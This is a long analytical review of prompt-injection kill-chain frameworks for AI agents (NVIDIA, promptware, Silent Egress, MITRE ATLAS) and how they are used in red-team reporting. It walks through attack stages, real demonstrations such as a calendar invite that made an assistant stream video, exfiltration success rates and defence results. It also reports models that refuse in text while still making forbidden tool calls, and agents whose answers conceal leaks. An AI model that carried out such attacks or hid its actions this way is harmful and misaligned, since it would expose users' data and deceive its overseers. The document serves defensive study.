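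NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since the defences it names include its own products, such as NeMo Guardrails and its jailbreak detection software. In the example, it expects detection tools only to make prompt injection harder, but it gives no measurements to show how much harder.

A demonstration by NVIDIA's team at Black Hat, reported by Witts, is better evidence that attacks of this general kind are possible. It showed how hidden instructions in an email could lead Microsoft Copilot to send people with payroll questions to a fraudulent site. Microsoft responded by restricting what the assistant could display, but researchers at Aim Labs later found ways around the restriction. Defences at the impact stage can therefore fail too, although NVIDIA says strong controls there can often contain an attack.

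*Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a later work by NVIDIA's red team from July 2026, gives a clearer idea of which defences to trust. In six months of testing agents, the team routinely got past instructions that told a model to behave safely and second models that judged inputs or outputs. The team recommends controls that the model cannot influence, starting with limits on who can use the agent. The kill chain includes both sorts of defence but does not rank them, so a company could put a weak measure at every stage and believe it was well protected.

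The same tests suggest that a defence can be useful without breaking the chain. When companies strictly limited an agent's outgoing network connections, the red team had to work through the agent itself, which slowed the team and made impact less reliable. The team could still often obtain passwords and other credentials through the chat. A report that marks each stage only as reached or not reached would omit this delay, which might give defenders time to respond.

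### Use in public red-team reports

No red team appears to have published findings organised by NVIDIA's five stages. NVIDIA's own team is the most likely to use them, but *AI Red Team* lists nine later posts up to July 2026, and none has the kill chain in its title. The July 2026 findings were a good opportunity to use it, but NVIDIA sorted them by four recurring failures: poor control over who can use the agent, tools that can run any code, unrestricted outgoing connections, and credentials stored where the agent can read them.

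These are weaknesses rather than stages, which probably suits that post better because its readers want to know what to fix, and one weakness can help an attacker at several stages. For example, the kill chain lists access control as a defence against recon, but the red team found that restricting access made agents much harder to test in general. But readers cannot reconstruct complete attacks from the four failures, and the post gives no figures for how many agents had each weakness or how many attacks ended in harm.

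Although most of them work at NVIDIA, Ghosh and colleagues did not sort their tests by the five stages either. They defined each scenario by where hostile text enters, the attacker's objective and where they measured the effects. These details are more exact than a stage name and would let another team repeat the measurement, but the stages are easier for people outside the project to understand.

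Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* uses the same name for a different, four-step sequence that, according to the company, fits most of the attacks it has conducted. The sequence begins with initial access, when the model receives untrusted content, followed by execution, when the model processes that content and starts to behave abnormally. The third step, which has "hijack" in its name, is a series of tool calls that the model triggers. In NVIDIA's version, a hijack occurs once the model's output serves the attacker, even if the model calls no tools. Two reports could therefore use "hijack" for different events, so a red team that refers to an "AI kill chain" needs to state whose version it is following.

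## The seven-stage promptware kill chain and its 36 incidents

Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 published attacks into their own seven stages, whereas NVIDIA illustrated its five stages with one invented application. Readers can therefore check how well the seven stages fit attacks, most of which other people carried out.

The four researchers are Oleg Brodt of Ben-Gurion University, Elad Feldman and Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard and the University of Toronto. Brodt, Nassi and Schneier published a five-stage version on 14 January 2026. Feldman joined them for the 10 February version, which has seven stages and many more cases.

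### Prompt injection as the way in

Brodt and colleagues object to the term "prompt injection" because it suggests a single, simple vulnerability. They use it only for the first stage of an attack, getting hostile text into the model. The attacker may then overcome the model's refusals, leave instructions in its memory, spread to other users and finally steal data or money. They compare these attacks to conventional malware campaigns such as Stuxnet and NotPetya.

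"The Promptware Kill Chain" argues that no one is likely to fix prompt injection in current language models, because they have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It therefore recommends that companies assume, as NVIDIA does, that attackers will get in, and concentrate on the later stages.

Kodem, an application security company, reviewed the paper's first version in *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026). It agrees that injection is an entry point and that the damage depends on what the system lets the model do next. But it disputes the claim that no boundary separates instructions from data. Kodem accepts that this is true inside the model but argues that the software around the model can still check tool calls, limit permissions and ask a person to confirm irreversible actions. The two differ mostly in emphasis, since Brodt and colleagues recommend similar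 controls.

The first version defines promptware as any input, such as text, images or audio, intended to exploit the language model in an application and trigger malicious activity using the application's permissions. Because the definition requires intent, it excludes some of the findings in Microsoft's records, such as the image generator that produced gender stereotypes for ordinary users. A red team that also tests for failures without an attacker would need another structure to describe them.

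Whether promptware is malware is less clear. Brodt and colleagues at first called it "a distinct class of malware". Kodem found the comparison imprecise because there is no executable program, the hostile text often survives only by chance, and its spread depends on how people work. The paper's second version calls promptware a malware execution mechanism, and its title changed from "Multi-Step Malware" to "Multistep Malware Delivery Mechanism". This wording is closer to Kodem's view, but the second version doesn't cite Kodem's review, and there appears to be no published reply to it.

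The word "promptware" also has an unrelated meaning. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) discusses "promptware engineering", a method for developing prompts with the discipline used to develop ordinary software.

### The seven stages and their dependencies

| Stage | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial access | Hostile instructions reach the model through prompt injection | No earlier stage |
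| 2. Privilege escalation | A jailbreak makes the model do what it would otherwise refuse | Initial access |
| 3. Reconnaissance | The instructions make the model reveal its data, abilities and connected services | Initial access and a successful jailbreak |
| 4. Persistence | The instructions survive in the application's memory or in data it retrieves | A place to store them |
| 5. Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Persistence, and the ability to fetch content from the internet |
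| 6. Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, devices or applications | The application's connections and permissions |
| 7. Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the final harm, such as data theft or fraud | The available tools and permissions, and whether a person must approve actions |

An attack can go straight from the first stage to the last. Brodt and colleagues accept that initial access is enough if the injected instructions ask for something the model would do anyway. They also say command and control is not strictly necessary. It lets the attacker change the goal of an attack already under way. Without it, the goal stays as it was at injection.

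Requiring a jailbreak before reconnaissance seems too strict. Microsoft's list of agent failures includes agents that reveal their own tools, and many assistants will describe what they can do if someone simply asks.

Persistence takes two forms. In the retrieval-dependent form, the hostile text sits in a store such as a mailbox and works only when the application retrieves it, which becomes less likely as newer content takes its place in the search results. In the retrieval-independent form, the text sits in a memory that the application adds to every conversation, so it is active whatever the user asks.

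Lateral movement has at least three mechanisms. An infected assistant may copy the hostile text into outgoing messages, which makes the attack a worm. It may use broad permissions to reach other applications on the same device. The text may also travel through an automatic data flow, such as when a customer's support ticket appears in the developers' task tracker, where a coding assistant later reads it.

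Attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once, and the boundaries between stages aren't always sharp. Brodt and colleagues therefore offer the framework as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". That is a sensible way to present a planning aid, but it is hard to reconcile with their use of the number of stages to measure how attacks have changed.

### Reconnaissance after entry

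In the Lockheed Martin and NVIDIA chains, the attacker studies the target first. Brodt and colleagues place reconnaissance third because they use the word for a step inside the application, where the injected instructions get the model to work out what data, services and abilities it has. An outsider usually can't see what a particular employee's assistant is connected to, but the assistant can. The model can then choose the attack's next step without further help from the attacker and without alerting the victim.

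This leaves no stage for research that the attacker does beforehand. In Microsoft's three-step operation, for example, the red team discovered an application's internal functions before it injected anything. Kodem criticised the first version for starting at initial access, because many preventive controls apply earlier, when the attacker chooses a target and prepares the hostile text. The second version added reconnaissance, but only after entry, so the criticism still applies.

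The name "reconnaissance" is also easy to misunderstand. When Brodt and colleagues summarised their kill chain in an essay on Schneier's blog, one commenter described reconnaissance as an attacker repeatedly questioning a model to test its limits, which is closer to the conventional meaning.

Only one of the 36 cases includes reconnaissance. Reconnaissance may be rare, or published accounts may omit it because the researchers already knew how the product worked.

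### Jailbreaking as privilege escalation

In conventional security, privilege escalation means moving from limited access to greater control, for example from an ordinary user account to an administrator's. Language models have no such accounts, so Brodt and colleagues define privilege as the extent to which a model will use abilities that its developers trained it to withhold. A jailbreak gives the attacker access to those abilities, much as an administrator's account gives access to restricted functions.

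Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as two steps of one attack, which suits a hostile email that has to both reach the model and overcome its refusals. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", treats them as separate attacks. In his account, prompt injection exploits an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, while a jailbreak defeats the safety training of the model itself.

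Kodem calls this an oversimplification. In its view, the boundary that matters is outside the model, in the permissions of its tools, the checks on its actions and the approvals required from people. Many serious failures need no jailbreak, and the attack on the email assistant may be one of them. Kodem worries that companies will improve their models' refusals while leaving permissions too broad. Kodem sells application security, so this view suits its business, but a reader of Schneier's blog independently made much the same point about agents' tools.

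McHugh (2026), of the AI security company Preamble, proposes a way around the problem in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*. He divides privilege escalation into two types. Alignment bypass defeats a model's trained refusals, while capability abuse makes an agent misuse permissions it already has. A record can contain either, both or neither. He classes EchoLeak, a 2025 attack that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, mainly as capability abuse, because Copilot already had access to the data.

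Separating alignment bypass from capability abuse is more useful in a finding than a single label because different people need to address them. Alignment bypass is for the people who train the model, and capability abuse is for whoever set the agent's permissions. McHugh has not yet shown that other analysts would apply the two types consistently, and he expects some disagreement over where one goal in an attack ends and the next begins.

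The choice also affects how many stages an attack appears to have. Brodt and colleagues record privilege escalation in one of their two worked examples because the hostile text contained an instruction to override the model's earlier instructions. Under McHugh's rules, that usually counts as a break from the trusted text, not escalation.

### A calendar invitation, stage by stage

Nassi and two other researchers published the other worked example in August 2025. The target was Google Assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini model.

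1. Initial access: the attacker shares a calendar event that contains hostile instructions. The assistant reads them when the user asks about upcoming meetings.
2. Privilege escalation: the instructions persuade the model to take on a role outside its normal task.
3. Reconnaissance: none.
4. Persistence: the event stays in the calendar and may take effect again whenever the assistant retrieves it, although retrieval isn't certain.
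5. Command and control: none.
6. Lateral movement: the assistant uses its permissions on the user's device to open the video-calling application Zoom.
7. Actions on objective: Zoom streams video of the user, who has no idea that this is happening. Brodt and colleagues class the attack as spyware.

The record shows how the attack got in, who the victim was and what harm resulted, and it suggests several places to intervene. For example, Google could separate the text of invitations from the user's requests, or ask the user before the assistant opens another application.

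But the attacker needed only one invitation for all five stages. Persistence comes from how calendars work, and lateral movement from permissions the assistant already had. The number of stages therefore depends on the product as much as on the attacker's effort.

The privilege escalation entry is also debatable. Opening an application is an ordinary task for a phone assistant, so a stricter analyst might record no jailbreak. The first version also recorded privilege escalation for this attack but attributed it to a different technique.

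### Defences at each stage

Brodt and colleagues assign 21 types of defence to the stages. They rate each one for its effect on usability and the effort of installing and maintaining it, based on their own judgement rather than measurements. Most of the defences only make a successful attack less likely or limit its damage. The ones that could prevent a stage entirely all make the product noticeably less useful.

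Seven of the defences apply to actions on objective, three to lateral movement, three to command and control, and none to reconnaissance. The essay on the model still advises companies to constrain reconnaissance.

The defences listed under privilege escalation mostly concern the model's training or the text it receives. Limiting an agent to the tools it needs is listed under lateral movement instead, because privilege is defined as the model's willingness. An engineer who looks under privilege escalation for advice on permissions will not find any, which gives some support to Kodem's concern about where companies will direct their efforts.

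### Choosing and coding the 36 cases

The cases run from February 2023 to January 2026. Brodt and colleagues describe them as prominent studies and real-world incidents that affected products in actual use. They report no rule for which cases were prominent enough, so another team could not repeat the selection.

The sample relies heavily on a few specialists. Judging by the reference list, 12 of the 36 cases come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, and three come from Nassi, one of the paper's four authors. Nassi's three are among the nine attacks with five stages, the highest number in the data. Including one's own work isn't improper, but someone who thinks about attacks in stages may well design and describe them that way.

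For each case, the researchers recorded which stages the attack reached. They give a fairly clear rule for one stage, command and control, which they count only if it works through prompts. Two cases meet that test. In October 2024, Rehberger showed that hostile text in ChatGPT's memory could make it repeatedly fetch new commands from web pages he controlled. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis showed something similar in Microsoft Copilot, although their instructions lasted only one session.

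In several other cases, including one with the coding agent Devin, the injected text made an agent run conventional malware, which then gave the attacker lasting access and remote control. Brodt and colleagues do not count this as command and control, because the model provided only the way in. That rule makes sense for a study of prompts, but a red team that stopped at the same point would leave out much of the attack. To describe the rest, it would need a conventional framework such as ATT&CK.

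The other stages leave more room for judgement. In the email assistant attack, everyone would record two stages, initial access and actions on objective. Someone could add persistence because the hostile message stays in the mailbox, which is why Brodt and colleagues count persistence for an email worm. Someone else might add privilege escalation, because the assistant obeyed an outsider instead of its user, and reconnaissance, because it looked for private messages. The same attack could then have from two to five stages, which is the full range found in the 36 cases.

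In January 2026, Kodem asked whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way. Researchers who code cases by hand often have a second person code them independently, then report how often the two agreed. The second version reports no such check.

Comparing the two versions gives some idea of the answer. The first version's table has only seven attacks, and one of them, a demonstration against Claude's computer-use feature, fills all five stages. In the second version, the same demonstration fills four of the seven stages. The first version's text treats remote control as the most advanced form of persistence, and its table lists it as the final outcome of one attack. The second version makes remote control a separate stage.

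In the first version, from January, Brodt and colleagues wrote that several studies had already demonstrated the complete chain. The second version, from February, added stages to the model, and attacks that had counted as complete no longer did. No attack has all seven stages, so it is worth giving the version when citing a number of stages.

### Checking the totals

The second version counts the stages by period. The last two columns below follow from its figures.

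| Period | Cases | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | 4 or more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% | 3.8 |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% | 4.0 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 61% | 3.8 |

In this table, 22 attacks have four or more stages, but the figure is "at least 21" in the abstract and "at least 15" in the introduction. These are compatible as minimums, but confusing for anyone citing them. The 15 matches the count for 2025–2026 alone. The 21 may come from a passage that counts two five-stage attacks in 2024, where the table has three.

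The figures for persistence in 2024 disagree too. The text gives both five and six cases, while the table of individual attacks shows five.

These discrepancies are small and don't change the general picture, but with so few cases, one coding decision can noticeably change a trend. If five attacks in 2024 had persistence, the share rose from 42% that year to 57% in 2025–2026. If six did, it rose from 50%, about half the increase. Hand-coded stages can support a rough statement, such as that most of these attacks had at least four stages, but they are much less suitable for measuring a trend.

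### Whether attacks grew longer

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks went from two or three stages to "routinely" having four or more. Stage counts do rise, but nearly all of the increase comes between 2023 and 2024, and 2023 has only three cases. Between 2024 and 2025–2026, the average rose only from 3.8 to 4.0. The share of attacks with at least four stages rose from 58% to 71%, but reclassifying two of the 2024 attacks would reverse that increase. They also call lateral movement a standard component, although it appears in only 8 of the 21 latest cases.

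Changes in the products could explain much of the increase. An attacker can't leave instructions in a chatbot that has no memory, or use it to reach applications it isn't connected to. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that the targets moved from simple chatbots to assistants with control over a device and tools that run code. The increase is a danger for a company deciding what to connect to its assistant, whatever the cause, but it doesn't show that attackers became more skilled.

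*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) supports this explanation. It reviews how attackers construct injected text, drawing on more than 440,000 examples from public datasets, and treats attacks through an agent's memory, its tools or other agents as new channels for familiar constructions. If this view is right, attackers may be using much the same methods on products that offer more ways to continue an attack.

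Publication probably also favours longer attacks. In 2023 a researcher could attract attention by showing that a web page could influence a chatbot at all. By 2025 that was well known, and a post or conference talk needed a new product, a new route or a worse outcome. Published attacks could therefore grow longer even if typical ones did not.

Collections of incidents like these 36 rarely include failed attempts. In two public competitions covered by Damianakis and Psounis, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective. The 36 cases show what researchers managed to do against particular products, but not how often a company should expect an attack to get that far.

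Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, and attackers may behave differently. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that earlier work had demonstrated these attacks in controlled settings. In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched for real attacks in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. Google searched for known patterns, had its Gemini model classify the results and then had people check them.

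Most of the injected instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to keep AI systems away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, and these were mostly simple. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025, but the number of malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

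This is good evidence that long attacks were not yet common on the public web in early 2026. It has little bearing on private channels, because the archive contains no emails, calendar invitations or internal documents, which many of the 36 attacks used as routes. A search for known patterns will also miss new ones. Google counted hostile pages but did not examine what would happen after a model read them, so its results can't be compared with the stage counts.

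Criminal interest seems to have grown since then. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents in this way.

Real losses have occurred, but they do not always fit the model well. In early 2025 someone stole about $105,000 in cryptocurrency from AiXBT, an AI trading agent, and the first version presents this as an example of promptware. The attacker had broken into the agent's dashboard and queued commands there. A complete description of the theft would have to start with that conventional break-in, which the seven stages do not cover.

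Kodem also criticised the first version for relying partly on media reports and blog posts, and asked for labels to separate peer-reviewed demonstrations from preprints, company posts and anecdotes. Many of the second version's sources are still blog posts and news reports. Some of these posts are first-hand accounts by the people who found the attacks, so they can be better evidence than blog posts usually are. But a short news item may not have enough detail to show whether an attack had three stages or five.

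## A measured five-step chain from web link to data leak

*Silent Egress*, a study from February 2026, reports success rates, which are missing from the incidents collected by Brodt and colleagues. It describes one kind of indirect prompt injection attack in five steps and runs it 480 times. In this attack, a web page leads an agent to send private data to an outsider. "Egress" is a networking term for data leaving a system.

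### The steps and what connects them

1. A link enters the session. The agent opens it, or builds a preview of it, automatically.
2. The page's content enters the model's input. The software puts it next to the user's request and any private data.
3. The model's behaviour changes. It treats the outsider's instructions as part of its task and prepares a tool call.
4. The agent calls the tool. The connected software carries out the request with the agent's permissions.
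5. Data leaves. The request reaches a server that the outsider controls.

The study describes each step and the mechanism that carries the attack to the next. Automatic fetching leads from the first step to the second, and the mixing of trusted and untrusted text leads from the second to the third. The model's tool call and the network connection carry the attack through the remaining steps. This helps an engineer because the company can change each mechanism.

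The chain also helps show where an attack failed. If a red team plants a hostile page and no data leaves, the agent may not have fetched the page, the model may have ignored it, or the network may have blocked the request. Unlike NVIDIA's stages, this chain separates the first two cases, because it has a separate step for the content reaching the model's input.

The chain is much narrower than the others. It has no stage for an attacker's research, for persistence or for spread to other users, and it ends when the data leaves.

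### 480 runs against one small model

The researchers built a test agent on their own machines, using a seven-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, which is small by current standards. They put made-up secrets into the model's input and gave the agent a hostile web page. One of their own servers stood in for the attacker's.

They varied where in the page the instructions sat (four places), whether the link led there directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was told to send the secret in one request or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times and counted a run as a success if any request from the agent reached the attacker's server.

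By that definition, 423 of the 480 runs (88%) succeeded. The abstract gives 89%, which matches only the runs with redirects. In 120 other runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server, which is good evidence that the hostile pages caused the requests. It is weaker evidence that the agent behaves well otherwise, since a harmless page presumably gave it no reason to contact that server.

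The definition of success is loose because a request can reach the server without carrying the secret. The study therefore also measured how often sensitive data appeared in the first request. The counts below are calculated from the study's published rates.

| | Secret in one request | Secret in pieces | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| A request reached the attacker's server | 238 (99%) | 185 (77%) | 423 (88%) |
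| The first request held sensitive data | 232 (97%) | 63 (26%) | 295 (61%) |

Someone could fairly quote either 88% or 61% as the result, so a finding has to give the definition along with the number. *The Framing Gap* (2026), another study of data theft through agents, uses a stricter definition that counts a leak only if the secret itself appears in a tool call to an untrusted address or in the agent's reply.

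Sending the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable but harder to notice. How much harder is uncertain, because the study's figures conflict with its definition. Under that definition, any fragment of the secret counts, and the rate for the first three requests can never be lower than the rate for the first alone. Yet for secrets sent in pieces, the study reports 26% for the first request and 16% for the first three, so either the definition or one of the figures must be wrong. The researchers also define a completion rate, the share of these runs in which every piece arrived, but don't report it, so readers can't tell how often the attacker would have obtained the whole secret.

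### Defences at different layers

The researchers then tested defences on one combination, in which the page body contained the instructions, the link was direct and the secret was sent in one request. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

| Defence | Agent attempted a request | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 67% | 67% |
| Labels marking outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
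| Warning and labels together | 57% | 57% |
| List of permitted sites | 100% | 0% |
| Check for suspicious destinations | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive words | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

Defences that relied on the model's cooperation worked poorly. The labels alone made no difference, and adding them to the warning stopped only three more runs out of 30, which could easily be chance. Controls outside the model stopped every request. NVIDIA's red team reached a similar view after six months of testing agents, so this part of the result has support beyond one small experiment.

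The rows for the two content filters are harder to interpret. A filter on outgoing requests should not change how often the model tries to send one, unless the model knows about the filter. The study suggests that the model avoided random-looking strings while one filter was active, but doesn't explain how it would have known. It also suggests that the sensitive-word filter reacted in only 23% of runs because the model sometimes rewrote the secret. But rewritten secrets should then have got past the filter, and none did. The column for attempts may not measure the same thing in every row.

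The perfect score for the list of permitted sites also comes from an easy test, because the researchers chose an attacker's address that was plainly not on the list. They acknowledge that real attackers could go through legitimate sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the same problem, since a link to a trusted site may forward the request somewhere else. OpenAI's agents therefore check the exact address and open it automatically only if an independent index has already found it on the public web, because such an address is unlikely to contain one user's private data. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI intends this check for cases where an attacker has already persuaded the agent, so it acts between the fourth and fifth steps.

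*Silent Egress* proposes, but does not test, a control that would follow the attack across several steps. The software would mark text from the web when it arrives and track which tool calls that text influenced. It could then block those calls, ask the user or record them for review. The control would not depend on recognising the secret, so it might also catch data sent in pieces.

### Why the rates differ

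The success rate of a whole attack is the product of the rates at its steps, as long as each rate is calculated only from runs that passed the previous step. For example, if five steps each succeed 90% of the time, the attack succeeds 59% of the time. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of false memories planted in agents, calculates its results this way, multiplying the share of hostile memories the agent stores, the share of those it later retrieves, and the share of those it then uses.

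In the runs where the agent was meant to send the secret in pieces, a request reached the server 77% of the time. The first request contained sensitive data in 34% of those cases, or 26% of all the runs of this type.

A report that gives only the overall rate doesn't show where the attack failed. In the defence tests, 0% of requests got out with either the list of permitted sites alone or the full set of defences. But the agent tried to send the data in every run with the list alone, and didn't try with the full set. An attacker who found a permitted route past the list would therefore probably succeed nearly every time. A company that saw only the two 0% results would think both setups were equally strong.

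A low overall rate can also have a temporary cause. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents against hostile posts on copies of two real sites. Depending on the model, the agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. *WASP* attributes this gap to the agents' limited ability, since many got lost on the way to the goal. Agents have become far more capable since then, so a company that felt safe because of the second range in 2025 would have been relying on a limitation that has since shrunk.

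Giving only the rate for an early step, by contrast, makes the attack look more successful than it was. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that agents clicked on hostile pop-ups in 52% of runs, while the attacker achieved their goal in 17%. They still consider the clicks worth reporting because a click can take the agent to pages with more hostile content.

Step rates and overall rates can also cover different attacks. In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 clicked on hostile page elements in only 1.9% of runs, which on its own would suggest the model was almost immune, but attacks on it succeeded in 15.2%. The overall rate can be higher because it includes attacks that altered the user's own instructions, which succeeded 32.9% of the time.

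*Silent Egress* gives less detail about each step than its chain would allow. It defines a rate for tool calls but does not report it for the 480 runs, and it has no rate for content entering the model's input. Most of its measurements cover the fifth step, and the attempts in the defence tests give a partial view of the fourth.

### A normal answer while data leaves

In 95% of the successful runs, the agent's final answer looked harmless. An agent writes text for the user and sends tool calls to connected software, and the text doesn't have to mention the calls. The network request can also be invisible to the user. OpenAI explains that a web address can contain private data, and that an agent may request that address in the background, for example to load an image.

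A red team that kept only the conversation from such a run would have a user's question about a web page and a sensible reply, but no finding to report. *ASEval* (2026) describes a similar case in which the agent reported only that it had submitted diagnostics, although its tool calls had sent credentials to an outside server.

The text can be even more misleading when the model refuses. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested how models with access to tools responded to harmful requests. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text 266 times, but in 211 of those cases it attempted the forbidden tool call anyway. Instructions that stressed safety greatly reduced such mismatches. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found the same problem in newer tests, and in some cases models acted on as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. These were not attacks through web pages,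 but a red team that read only the text would have recorded them as successful refusals.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the agent's action and its answer separately. It analysed the public competition against 13 frontier models that CAISI also worked on. In most scenarios, an automatic check looked for the harmful action and a language model judged whether the final answer hid it. An attack had to pass both to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on the answer, so its published success rate was 8.5%. That figure suits a study of hidden attacks, but it leaves out almost half of the harmful actions, which can still do damage when the answer reveals them, for example by deleting a user's file.

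A red team needs the record of tool calls or network traffic as well as the text to show this kind of data exposure. Dziemian and colleagues note that users can often see a history of tool calls, but that these logs are too long and complex to check effectively.

Network traffic can show that an agent exposed data, but not that a hostile page caused the exposure, because agents also expose data without an attacker. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave agents 12 ordinary tasks. Agents that completed a task often also read data they didn't need or disclosed it to the wrong people. To show that a hostile page caused a leak, a red team needs a comparison like the 120 harmless runs in *Silent Egress*.

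### How far the results apply

The researchers made the test easy for the attacker by placing the secrets directly in the model's input, giving the model very short instructions and spelling out how to call the tools. They describe their success rates as a lower bound because they used simple attacks. But the easy setting also raises the rates, so the success rate against real products could be higher or lower than 88%.

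They also argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. Results for frontier models so far do not support this. In the competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. The Decoder reports that the later Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a more general test attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

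Low success rates for fixed attacks can rise sharply when the attacker is able to revise them, though. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) first tried existing attacks on seven models and succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise each attack up to 64 times, success rates rose to 31% to 95%. They also varied with the type of goal. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks that only required a changed answer, but on 8% of those that required a change in the application. A leak through a tool call might therefore have a different rate from either.

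*Silent Egress* covers only data sent through web requests and does not test any commercial product. Its percentages apply to one small model in one setting. The gap between answer and action is much more likely than those percentages to appear elsewhere, because many agents share the design that causes it.

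## MITRE ATLAS case studies and Attack Flow diagrams

*Silent Egress* measured one type of attack on one test agent. ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, covers many more types, but it mostly describes how attacks worked, not how often they succeed. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, so it also groups techniques under tactics. Each ATLAS case study describes one attack step by step. Attack Flow, a separate MITRE project, provides a format for diagramming the steps of an attack.

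### How ATLAS records a case

An ATLAS case has a number, such as AML.CS0051, and four main parts:

- Summary: a short account of the attack and its outcome.
- Target: the product or organisation that the actor attacked.
- Actor: whoever carried out the attack, such as a criminal group, a security company or a single researcher.
- Steps: an ordered list in which each step has a tactic, a technique and a description of what the actor did.

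The description of each step is its procedure, so each step combines all three levels of detail. Readers therefore don't have to work out which tactic belongs to which step of the procedure, as they do with Microsoft's record.

ATLAS case records vary in how many steps they have and in whether the actor is a person or a company. On PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS cases, *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* has 10 steps and lists Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, as the actor. *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* has 18 steps and lists HiddenLayer, an AI security company.

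These steps are much smaller than the stages of a kill chain. Brodt and colleagues' kill chain has only seven stages, so an 18-step ATLAS case isn't necessarily longer or more advanced than an attack that covers five of those stages. Step counts are comparable only within one framework, and even there they depend on how finely the analyst divided the attack.

None of the four parts requires a success rate, a number of attempts or the permissions the attack used. A red team could put these facts in the summary or in a step's description. But other people would then have to read every case to find them, whereas they can search for a technique by its number.

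### Exercises, incidents and maturity levels

According to MITRE (2023), ATLAS draws on observations of real attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by AI red teams and security groups. In one real attack it cites, fraud against a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system caused more than $77 million in losses. Case records label such demonstrations as exercises, and both PromptRiskDB pages above carry that label.

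Outside descriptions of ATLAS can easily lose the distinction. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, from the security training company EC-Council, calls all of the cases "real-world case studies", so a reader might assume that criminals carried out every attack in the collection.

In September 2025, MITRE also started to grade the evidence for each technique. There are three maturity levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
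- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The test in *Silent Egress* used a small model on the researchers' own machines, so it would probably support only a rating of "feasible". The same result from a Microsoft red team testing one of the company's products would support "demonstrated".

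Each technique has its own maturity level, even in a case labeled as an exercise, so an exercise can contain techniques that criminals have already used elsewhere. Knowing this is useful to a product team that might otherwise dismiss a red team's finding as artificial.

The levels don't measure how common or how dangerous a technique is. A technique that worked only once, against an old product, keeps the level "realized". Analysts may also disagree about whether a test system was realistic enough for a technique to count as "demonstrated".

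### Growth and release schedule

ATLAS has grown quickly. The first row of the table comes from MITRE's release notes, and the second from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. The third row's figures for tactics, techniques and sub-techniques come from Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), which also cites MITRE, and its figures for mitigations and case studies come from EC-Council.

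| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 | 68 |

Secondary sources often appear to disagree about the size of ATLAS because some give old figures and some count differently. For example, EC-Council's figure of 178 techniques is the sum of the 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques that Expel lists.

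MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly, with three updates in 2024 and five in the first ten months of 2025. According to Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, it now publishes a release every month. Version numbers now contain the date, so the July data file is labeled 2026.07 (MITRE, 2026). A red team that cites ATLAS should include the version number, since counts and technique names may be out of date within weeks.

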